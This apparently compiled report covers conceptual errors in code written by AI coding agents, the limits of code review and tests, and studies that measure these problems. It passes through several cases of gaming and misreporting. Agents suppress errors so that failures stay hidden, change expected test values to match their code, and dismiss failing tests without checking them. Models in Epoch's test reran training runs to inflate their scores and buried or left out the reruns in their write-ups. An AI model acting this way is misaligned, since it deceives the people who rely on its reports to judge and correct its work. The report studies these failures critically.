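# Conceptual errors in AI-written code and the limits of human review

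## What is a conceptual error, and what is code review for?

A conceptual error is a fault in code that runs but is based on a misunderstanding of the task, the domain (such as billing or medicine) or the surrounding system. The program returns a wrong answer or does something nobody wanted, but it does not crash and no tool prints a warning. A person can notice the error only if they know what the program should have done.

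Programmers have always made conceptual errors, but the subject has become more pressing because coding agents now write a large share of new code. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base (the source files that make up a program), edits files, runs commands and submits a finished change. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, said that these systems now make "subtle conceptual errors" rather than simple syntax errors, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

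In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the product. Many teams rely on review to catch problems their tools miss, so the value of human oversight of coding agents depends largely on how often reviewers notice conceptual errors.

### From a request to a merged change

On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and collaborating on source code, a developer describes a task in a chat message or an issue (a ticket that records a bug or a request) and assigns it to an agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the company's own agent then explores the repository (the stored code and its history) and edits files on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version untouched. It works in a temporary computing environment, in sessions of at most 59 minutes, and can run automated tests and linters, programs that check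 code for suspicious patterns and breaches of style. By default it can access only the repository the developer specified, so it won't have a business rule that exists only in a contract, another repository or a colleague's memory unless somebody supplies it.

The agent's work arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a team reviews before merging it into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request contains a description and discussion, the results of automatic checks such as tests and builds, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Reviewers mainly read the diff. They comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve. Once the change has passed the required reviews and checks, someone can merge it.

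Teams can set how many approvals a change needs. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot for a change in a repository that requires approvals, that developer's own approval does not count and another reviewer must approve. Since September 2026, a required approval no longer has to come from a person. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that GitHub's AI reviewer, which examines a change and reports faults or gives a verdict, can submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, so a repository's settings now determine whether a person has to review a change before it is merged. Administrators can restrict the feature to certain file paths, and any new commit (a further saved edit) cancels the approval.

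### Errors that tools detect and errors that they do not

A syntax error, such as a missing colon, breaks the grammar of the programming language. The parser, which analyses source text before anything runs, stops at the error. *Errors and Exceptions*, in the Python documentation, shows how it then prints the offending line and marks where it found the problem. A type error applies an operation to the wrong kind of value, such as adding the number 2 to the text '2'. In languages like Java, the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, reports most type errors before the program runs. Python reports them when execution reaches the line, unless the team uses a separate type checker. A runtime error happens when a well-formed program meets a situation it cannot handle, such as division by zero, and it appears only when the input leads the program to the faulty line.

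None of these tools has access to what the developer wanted. To detect a conceptual error, somebody has to compare the code's behaviour with a specification, which states in words or in a formal language what the code must do. Often no complete specification is written down. Tests cover part of one, provided that whoever wrote them understood what the code must do.

Suppose a manager at an online shop asks for a function that gives a customer's total for "last month". Three attempts at it differ only in their last line. The field `paid_at` holds the time of payment in UTC, the international reference time.

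```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta, timezone

def last_month_total(orders):
    since = datetime.now(timezone.utc).date() - timedelta(days=30)

    # Version one
    return sum(o.amount for o in orders if o.paid_at.date() >= since

    # Version two
    return sum(o.amount for o in orders if o.paid_at.date() >= since)

    # Version three
    return sum(o.amount for o in orders
               if o.paid_at and o.paid_at.date() >= since)
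```

Version one is missing its closing bracket, so the parser rejects it before any of it runs. Version two works until it reaches an unpaid order. That order's payment time is empty, so the program can't get a date from it and stops with an error message that gives the line. Version three skips unpaid orders and runs without errors.

Version three is also wrong. The shop uses "last month" to mean the previous calendar month in the customer's own time zone, but version three adds up the last 30 days, with each day starting at midnight UTC. Suppose a customer in Tokyo, which is nine hours ahead of UTC, paid $100 at 8 a.m. on 1 February, $40 at noon on 20 February and $60 at noon on 5 March. On 10 March, the correct total for last month is $140. Version three returns $100 because its 30 days start on 8 February, so it leaves out the first payment and includes the one in March. A developer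 who notices the 30-day error and switches to the calendar month, but leaves the dates in UTC, gets $40 because the first payment was made at 11 p.m. on 31 January in UTC.

Nothing in version three looks out of place, and 30 days is one ordinary meaning of "last month". Such a change is a plausible-but-wrong patch if it passes the available tests, and it becomes an escaped error if it passes every check and someone merges it. The billing rule appears nowhere in the diff, so the change is also a delocalised defect, which a reader can recognise only with information from outside the lines in view.

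### Neighbouring labels

Researchers have no agreed name for conceptual errors, and counts from different studies seldom cover quite the same thing. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies and classed two common labels, semantic bugs and logic bugs, as types of functional bug. It defines a semantic bug as valid code that does not express what the developer meant, and a logic bug as a fault in the algorithm or the business rule. These labels are little guide to how easily a bug can be detected. The survey's example of a semantic bug is a function that applies a text operation to a number and crashes, so a single run with the right input exposes it. A much clearer example of a misconception is a smart contract that held every amount in the cryptocurrency Ether although the lease agreement stated them in dollars, which the survey lists under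 other functionality bugs. Some writers use the term "design error", usually for a fault in the plan of a change rather than in any one line.

Other studies classify errors by their cause. The labelling guide in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates a misunderstanding, where the assistant works in the wrong direction, from an execution error, where the direction is right but the implementation has a bug. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 working sessions, similarly distinguishes misread intent from faulty implementation. In one case of misread intent, an agent that had to add pagination built an endlessly scrolling page when the developer wanted separate pages to click through. An agent can also misunderstand the existing program. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) treats an agent's claims about the requirements, the original code and the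 effect of its own change as separate sources of error.

Conceptual errors and implementation errors are hard to tell apart in practice. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, defines an implementation error as "correct intent, wrong code", and its examples include joining the right tables on the wrong key and filtering with a wrong boundary. But a wrong key may well come from misunderstanding what the key identifies. Version three is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have taken "last month" to mean 30 days, or it may have planned to use the calendar month and then written the wrong boundary. Either mistake would produce the same code and the same wrong total for the customer.

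The distinction between conceptual errors and simpler ones matters to people who have to find the fault. Gao and colleagues cite an online survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found syntax bugs the easiest to fix. The respondents listed misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases among the faults that are hard to diagnose.

### What code review is for

Code review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described the inspection, a formal procedure in which a group with assigned roles prepared separately, met to go through the code line by line, recorded the defects and followed up on the repairs. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that his inspections found 82% of all the defects ever found in the product. That total excludes defects nobody found, so the true share was probably lower.

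Inspections were slow, partly because people had to meet in a room. In one study, a fifth of the time from start to finish was lost to scheduling. Open-source projects, whose members seldom met, reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s. Reviewers then began using tools, such as pull requests, that show the diff and attach discussion to particular lines. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) define the modern practice by four traits: it is informal, it uses tools, participants need not be present at the same time, and it concentrates on changes to the code. At Google, where they did their study, more than 25,000 developers made over 20,000 changes each workday, and most changes had a single reviewer. This kind of review gives a change much less scrutiny than Fagan's meeting did, and it was workable partly because the changes were small.

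Code review took on more aims as it became lighter. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but only a small proportion of comments were about defects, and most of those concerned small, low-level logic errors. Teams gained more in shared knowledge, awareness of each other's work and better solutions. The study also found that the main difficulty in reviewing is understanding the change, which bears directly on conceptual errors. Its comment counts do not include the defects reviewers missed, so they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

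Google originally introduced code review for maintainability. An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company wanted to force developers to write code that others could understand, which makes it easier to alter later. Expectations of review at Google also vary with who is reviewing. According to *Modern code review*, Reid's notes on the Google study, teammates look to review for education and accident prevention, while other teams use it for gatekeeping.

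Some practitioners would drop finding bugs from the list. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, argues that people tire, overlook what they are not looking for and cannot concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time, so tests and linters should catch bugs and review should pass on a team's habits. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, sees review mainly as a way to keep the code base healthy, and takes up the developer David Poll's question, "Should this be part of my product?" That question covers more than bugs, and for version three the answer would be no. But a reviewer would have to know how the shop bills to answer it, and Glyph's tests would help only if their author knew this too.

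The last aim of code review is accountability. When a reviewer approves a change, someone other than its author takes some responsibility for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and Debian, a project that maintains a free operating system, require human review of every pull request partly for this reason. The paper's survey at a large software company suggests that AI is shifting the aims of review. Of the 322 developers who answered the question, 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. These answers are perceptions, and reviewers who spend more effort don't necessarily find more errors.

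### Measuring what a reviewer catches

Three rates describe how well a reviewer, human or AI, tells wrong changes from correct ones. A hypothetical set of 100 pull requests, 20 of which contain a conceptual error, can illustrate them.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct changes | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer identifies (in this case 12 of 20, or 60%). The false acceptance rate, which some papers call false success, is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer approves (8 of 20, or 40%). The false alarm rate is the share of correct changes that the reviewer rejects (4 of 80, or 5%).

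A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects every change detects every error. The proportion of changes that are wrong also matters. If only 5 changes in 100 were wrong, a reviewer who detects 60% of wrong changes and rejects about 5% of correct ones would stop 3 wrong changes and turn away about 5 correct ones, so most rejections would be mistaken. Every false alarm adds to the review burden, the time, attention and effort that people spend on reviewing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, instead raises the false acceptance rate.

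Studies also differ in what they count as a detection. In the table, a rejection counts even if the reviewer objected to a variable name and never saw the real fault. A stricter method counts a detection only if the reviewer pointed to the fault itself. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI reviewers. It takes changes that each introduced a bug that developers later confirmed, and measures how often that bug appears among the reviewer's first few findings. Since every change in the collection contains a known bug, its method gives a detection rate but no false alarm rate.

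## Which conceptual errors do coding agents make, and how often?

The number of conceptual errors that reach a product depends on how many the agent makes and what share reviewers catch. Programmers and researchers have described these errors in some detail but counted them less well. Most available figures are for things that are easier to find, such as failed tests, risky code patterns or later bug fixes.

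Two useful descriptions of coding agents' errors date from around the start of 2026. Karpathy's, written in January, is one programmer's impression after a few weeks in which the share of his coding that he left to agents rose from about 20% to about 80%. The other comes from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, whose members built more than 15 applications with five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit. They recorded every failure, from small display faults to crashes, and sorted the hundreds of cases into nine patterns. They did not publish how often the failures occurred.

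### Misunderstanding the request

According to The Decoder, Karpathy complained that models make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking. He also said they don't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or object when they should.

DAPLab encountered this in a journal app. A button was supposed to send the user's entry to an outside AI service and display a short summary. The service requires a key, a secret code that identifies the customer. The agent had no key and wrote a placeholder into the program rather than asking for one. The request failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day instead of a summary.

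A wrong assumption does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. In addyo's *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, a software engineer describes agents that misunderstand something early and build a whole feature on the mistake, which the developer doesn't notice until five pull requests later. By then each new change is consistent with the code around it, so a reviewer who compares the diff with the existing program will find no contradiction.

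Agents also misread stated requirements. In a shopping app that DAPLab describes, orders over $40 were supposed to get 10% off the whole cart. The agent instead took 10% off each item that cost more than $40. For two $30 items, the correct total is $54, but the agent's version charges $60. For a single $50 item, both versions charge $45, so a developer who tried only that case would think the rule worked.

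Misreadings were common in early code-writing models. Tambon and colleagues examined 333 bugs by hand and sorted them into ten patterns, of which misinterpretation and missing corner cases were the most frequent, according to the summary in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026). The models included CodeGen, which is several generations behind today's agents, so the proportions may have changed. The broader survey by Gao and colleagues found that the literature most often reports functional bugs (which include semantic and logic bugs) and stability bugs, though that ranking depends partly on what researchers chose to look for. Practitioners cited in the survey said misunderstandings were harder to fix than other bugs because they had to prompt the model again or rewrite much of the code themselves.

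### Misunderstanding the existing program

Other errors come from misunderstanding the existing code. One of DAPLab's applications had to update tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. Each database record held two identifiers, one for the record and one for the ticket. The update needed the ticket's identifier, but the agent passed the record's. If both are stored as text, a type checker will accept either.

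A code base also has conventions, many of them unwritten, about where things belong and what has to change together. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues give two examples from open-source projects. In *instructor*, the agent Devin edited a file, and the maintainer told it to leave that file alone. The next revision still contained some of the edits, so the maintainer had to ask again before merging. In Kiln, OpenAI's agent Codex submitted a change, and a reviewer had to ask for the return types (the kinds of value that functions give back) to be updated in the concrete classes too.

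Duplicated functionality is a milder error of this kind. In one DAPLab case, the agent wrote the same connection code into two functions. In another, it wrote out a full algorithm for comparing two pieces of text although an existing library would have done the job. Both programs can give correct answers when merged but cause problems later, for example when an access code changes and a developer updates only one copy. Karpathy noticed a related habit of writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do, though agents shortened the code as soon as he asked. DAPLab found that failures increased as the number of files grew.

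An agent that misunderstands a program may also repair the wrong part of it. The best-documented example is in *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026), the development history of Extractor, a tool written entirely by Claude models that recovers message formats from Apple's compiled programs. The tool was missing values from some long lists of constants. The agent proposed raising the limit on how many instructions the tool scans, and said that changing any other constant in the tool's code would not help. The user asked for a test first. The agent ran the tool on 752 lists with limits of 1,000, 4,000 and 30,000 instructions and recovered no additional values. The bug was in how the tool decoded jump tables, which direct a program to one of several places in its code. Without the test, the user would have merged a plausible repair that left the bug in place.

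### Code that conceals its own failures

An agent can also hide a failure. In another version of DAPLab's journal app, the summary failed on the server, and the agent's code caught the error and wrote it to a console that only developers look at. The user kept seeing "Generating…". One of DAPLab's three main findings is that agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep an application running.

A short function for the online shop has the same fault:

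```python
def record_payment(order):
    try:
        database.save(order)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not save payment")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

A function tries to save a payment. If the database is down, it writes a warning to a log and then reports success anyway, so the customer sees a confirmation for a payment the shop has no record of. The mistake is to assume that the payment went through because the program didn't crash. Fallback code, which runs when the normal route fails, is often sensible. For example, a shop might show yesterday's exchange rate if it labels the rate as old.

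In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) uses a very similar function to illustrate the kind of code his scanner looks for, which is code that can hide a failure, such as error handlers that suppress every exception. He ran the scanner on 955 files from changes attributed to AI agents and 955 files by people, matched on programming language and size, with at most four human files from any one repository. It reported 415 high-severity findings in the agents' files and 231 in the human ones, or 0.435 against 0.242 per file. The agents' rate was higher in all three languages, at 2.3 times the human rate in Python, 1.9 times in JavaScript and 1.4 times in TypeScript.

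Most of the agents' excess failures were in exception handling, where the scanner recorded 263 for agents and 185 for people. Several other checks had nearly equal counts, and people had more failures than agents in unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80). This makes it less likely that the scanner simply flags whatever agents write.

A finding in this study is a match with a pattern, and nobody confirmed that the matches were bugs. Parris notes that some of these patterns are deliberate. His lab makes the scanner, and he designed its checks around faults he had already noticed in AI-written code, so the comparison covers few of the faults that people might make more often. A few files can also move the averages. In his earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript, and there was no real difference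 between AI-written and human-written Python. He also did not match the files by purpose, although a program that calls outside services needs far more error handling than one that does arithmetic.

Parris suggests that training is responsible. In his account, people who rate a model's output mark down a crash more than a wrong result that raises no error, so training may favour code that keeps running. This is a reasonable guess, but he can't test it with his data. He proposes comparing models before and after this kind of training as future work.

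### Unsound methods in research code

Research code can also go wrong when it carries out an experiment exactly as described, because the experiment may not support its conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

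The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting their papers. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, mainly because of problems with the reasoning and the choice of data.

One question was how to detect when a prediction model's input data has shifted away from its training data. The agent considered six approaches, discarded each within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that signals from inside the model give no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail. The agent had also tested its ideas mostly on artificial shifts it had created. In the other project, on the personalities that language models adopt, the grader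 thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. A reviewer who checked only that the code matched its description could have approved both projects.

AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the problems recurred, though this time the agent found a data set with a real shift.

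Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and each had already answered the question in their own way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Because the task required a paper, an agent could not simply report that it had made no progress.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. At equal training time, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

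Both models had reported better results than these. They reran nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten identical runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even when the technique has no effect. Both models recognised in their transcripts that reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

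These reruns are therefore not misunderstandings in the usual sense, but they are just as hard for a person reading the code to spot. Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in their agents' final papers. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy a reader.

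Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of that method, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several experiments with negative results. Both models attempted the right method, but neither implemented it well enough to fully solve the task.

### Errors inside one agent-written project

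Leith's record of Extractor comes closest to providing an error rate for ordinary development. Claude wrote the tool's 21,000 lines of code and a test suite of about the same size over several weeks, in response to 678 instructions from a user. A repository's history normally contains only committed work, but Leith also had transcripts of the agent's sessions, which include the errors it fixed along the way.

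He searched the transcripts for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a successful run of the same tests. In some of these sequences, the agent had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. An AI model separated these from real errors, and a person checked every case it classed as a defect.

Of 105 code-generation events, 15 (14.3%) introduced an error that the agent's own tests caught before the commit. The new test was wrong in eight of them, and in three the agent had made a correct change but had not updated the tests that depended on it. The other four (3.8% of all events) were errors in the tool's own logic. With so few cases, that rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 9%.

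This count omits every error that the tests missed. If the agent misunderstood a message format and wrote a test based on the same misunderstanding, the test would pass and the event would count as clean. The 14.3% is a rate of errors caught, and it probably under-represents conceptual errors. Some faults surfaced later, for example when two of the tool's decoding methods disagreed or another program rejected its output. Excluding housekeeping, 10% to 14% of commits responded to a problem, including failed tests. Leith compares this with a median of 20% for corrective work across 7,557 GitHub projects, but Extractor was only weeks old, which left little time to discover its bugs.

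Leith also checked what the agent told its user. He split its responses into separate statements, focusing on the conclusions and summaries a person would be most likely to read. He then had two AI models from competing companies compare about 3,900 of these statements with the code and its later history. A person rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement. The table gives one model's results, and the other's were similar.

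| What the agent was doing | Accurate statements |
|---|---|
| Reporting a fact, such as a test result | 94.3% |
| Explaining how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposing a fix | 79.4% |

The accuracy figure for fixes is low partly because it counts a proposed fix as inaccurate if the user chose not to adopt it. Excluding those proposals raises the figure to about 93%. Even when fixes are left out, 22% to 23% of responses had at least one inaccurate statement, because a single response contains several statements.

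In one case the user could not find a file that the agent had mentioned. The agent explained that the file was in its own isolated environment, which the user could not access. Moments later it ran the same command there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed without the agent noticing. A reviewer who relies on an agent's explanation of a change could be misled in the same way, and on this project the agent's explanations were less reliable than its statements of plain fact. The rates come from one user and one unusual tool, so they may not apply to other work.

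### Do agents err more than people?

Developers often report that AI-written changes are subtly wrong, but these reports don't include a comparison with human code. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI reviewer, reported that pull requests written with AI contained about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by people. The company benefits if customers believe that AI-written code needs more review. It also counted any issue raised about a change, whether or not the issue would have caused a failure.

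Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted bugs found after a change was merged. They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. They then looked for later commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", and traced the lines that each fix changed back to the commit that introduced them. A pull request counted as bug-inducing if it contained a commit that introduced any of those lines.

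They also divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In every part, the agents' pull requests were less often bug-inducing than the human ones. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was very small. This is good evidence against a large rise in detected bugs among merged changes.

| Source | What it counts | When agents wrote the code | Agents compared with people |
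|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Issues raised about pull requests | By December 2025 | About 1.7 times as many |
| Parris | High-severity pattern matches per file | By August 2025 | 1.8 times as many |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged pull requests later traced as the source of a bug | By November 2025 | About the same or fewer |

These results can all be right. A reviewer may raise an issue that the author then fixes before the merge, and many issues never turn into bugs. The method that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used is especially likely to miss concealed failures, because nobody fixes a bug they haven't noticed. For example, code that reports success after losing a payment could stay in a project for months and be counted as clean.

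The comparison may also favour agents in other ways. Developers gave the agents mostly repetitive, well-structured work such as documentation, dependency updates and tests, and the researchers did not match the agents' and people's changes by task. Documentation changes, for example, are very unlikely to introduce bugs. The sample also contains only merged changes, so it excludes patches that pass every test but that maintainers reject. In the full data set, maintainers had merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and roughly 85% of people's, so they had already filtered out more of the agents' work.

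Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues of 717 agent pull requests, which found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed human feedback or additional commits from reviewers. The bug rates therefore describe agents together with the people who chose their tasks and checked their work. None of the three comparisons shows whether an agent working alone makes more conceptual errors than a person given the same task.

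All three are also about code from 2025 or earlier. The failures DAPLab reported date from November 2025, when its members ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two of the five tools, and Karpathy was describing the models of that winter. Agents have improved a good deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR. The older rates may well be too high for current agents on the same tasks.

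But agents still make errors of judgement. The mistaken diagnoses in Extractor and the unsound experiments both come from 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when tested on real tasks from its own work. That result isn't a count of coding errors, but it suggests that people will keep finding faults in agents' work as they hand over harder tasks, even if the error rate on any fixed task falls.

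## Why do these errors pass compilers and tests?

Every automatic check compares code with something else and can find only the faults which that comparison reveals. A parser compares the text with the language's grammar, and a type checker compares parts of the program with one another. Version three of the online shop's function passes both checks, because correct Python can express either 30 days or a calendar month.

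A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The expected result can capture what the code is meant to do, but only if whoever writes the test knows what that is. Researchers call the task of working out the correct result the oracle problem, and *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) describes it as a major bottleneck in automated testing. Even formal verification, which proves that code meets a specification on every input, depends on someone writing the right specification.

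A test suite is a partial specification because it defines the correct output only for the inputs its author thought of.

### Which tests expose the "last month" error

Suppose a developer tests version three on data for a customer in Tokyo. Each test sets the program's clock to noon UTC on a chosen date and supplies one payment made at noon Tokyo time.

| Date on the clock | Payment in the test | Version three returns | Correct total |
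|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | $40 on 20 February | $40 | $40 |
| 10 March | $70 on 3 November | $0 | $0 |
| 1 May | $30 on 1 April | $30 | $30 |
| 10 March | $60 on 5 March | $60 | $0 |
| 10 March | $100 on 1 February | $0 | $100 |

The first three tests pass, and they look like a sensible suite, with a recent payment, an old one and one on the first day of a month. The test with the clock at 1 May passes by luck, because April has 30 days and counting back 30 days lands on 1 April. Only the payments on 5 March and 1 February expose the error.

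If a developer then switched the code to the calendar month but left the dates in UTC, the code would pass all five tests. A test with a payment at 8 a.m. on the first of the month, as in the earlier example, would reveal that second mistake.

Many teams track coverage, the share of lines that their tests run. Coverage doesn't help here, because a test with a single paid order runs every line of version three.

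Even a test with the right input can miss the error. An agent that takes "last month" to mean 30 days might well choose the payment on 5 March and write $60 as the expected result. The test would pass, then fail once somebody corrected the function.

### Tests written by the same agent

Coding agents usually write tests for their own code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) considers these tests weak evidence that the code is correct, partly because a misreading of the specification can end up in both the code and the tests. The code can also influence the tests directly, because a language model bases what it writes next on what is already in the conversation.

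*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this second effect. Five models wrote short programs from task descriptions, and the researchers kept the wrong programs that ran without crashing. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when written in the original conversation and 25% when written in a new one. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines, so coverage does not explain the difference. Models given both the task description and the code did barely better than models given only the code.

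Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers discarded faults that were easy to expose and kept the hardest one for each task. They also used mostly small or old models. The comparison between the rates is still informative, as is the finding that models that had never seen the faulty code missed three quarters of the faults.

The problem is worse when the model has no description of what the code should do. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, introduced small faults into 145 past pull requests from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so a correct repair would make them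 fail. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

In one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the call should raise an error. When the researchers followed such tests through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% still enforced the faulty behaviour at the end of the period. These were mechanical faults, such as a swapped operator, rather than misunderstandings, but a model that treats existing code as correct will copy either kind into its tests.

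Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, ran six current models as agents on 17 tasks with detailed specifications. The tasks were in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it, but in 249 of the 1,020 runs the submitted code failed an independent evaluation. The researchers examined how the agents had checked the code in those runs.

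| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Relied on general properties that wrong code can also have | 70.3% |
| Shared an error or unchecked assumption with the code | 28.5% |
| Changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% |
| Allowed too large a margin of error | 4.4% |

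One failure could show several weaknesses. Kimi K3, for instance, misinterpreted a property of a material and used the same misinterpretation to calculate its expected results. On another task, it wrote a correct expected value but changed it to match its code's output when the two differed. GPT-5.6 Sol made the more ordinary mistake of testing its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape.

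Three AI judges initially assigned these labels, and a fourth model decided the 145 of 249 cases in which they disagreed about at least one label. The shares are approximate, but they suggest that missing cases are more common than a shared misunderstanding, which appeared in 71 runs, or about 7% of the total. A misunderstanding can also lead to missing cases, because it affects which cases an agent thinks of. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls one such pattern "confirmatory self-testing," in which the agent tries only cases that its own assumption allows, like testing version three only with payments from the middle of last month.

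A larger test on ordinary software had less favourable results. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build 73 features in stages, with a written specification for each stage and tests hidden from the agents. In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agent ran on its own work passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely above the 50.4% rate for all stages.

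Much of this came from earlier mistakes. Agents seldom retested earlier stages, and after a failed stage they missed the old error about 95% of the time. When the previous stage had failed, 75.5% of the agents' passing self-tests were misleading, compared with 28.7% when it had passed. Agents also dismissed test failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its change or predated it, but in only 23 of those 321 had it run the same test on the starting code to check.

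Misreadings account for some of the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which no earlier error was present, the agent's tests covered every stated criterion and passed, and the hidden tests still failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. In a sample of 60 such stages, the first expectation that the agent's code failed was written in the specifications in 34 cases, followed from them in 12, and followed from the existing code in the other 14, so the failures were not simply due to unfair hidden tests.

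Sion and April, however, provide some evidence that shared misunderstandings may be rare when the agent is capable and the specification leaves little to interpret. They gave an agent precise specifications for three services that keep records between requests. Its programs were correct, so its code and tests shared no misreading, but its tests were incomplete. When the researchers planted 46 faults, a model working in a fresh conversation, at first without the agent's code or reasoning, detected more of them than the agent's tests did. Using a model from another company did not improve detection further. Everyday requests, with phrases such as "last month", leave more to interpret than these specifications did.

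### What maintainers rejected after the tests had passed

Tests that people wrote are also incomplete. The best evidence comes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, because researchers can collect many agents' solutions to the same task and recheck them. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark consists of 500 human-validated issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. An automatic grader runs two sets of tests on each solution, and the agent doesn't see either set. One set comes from the pull request that originally fixed the issue, and the other checks that existing functions still work.

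In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed agents' solutions as they would any pull request. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests from agents, most of which had passed the grader, and 47 patches by people, without being told which were which. They either accepted each one or asked for changes.

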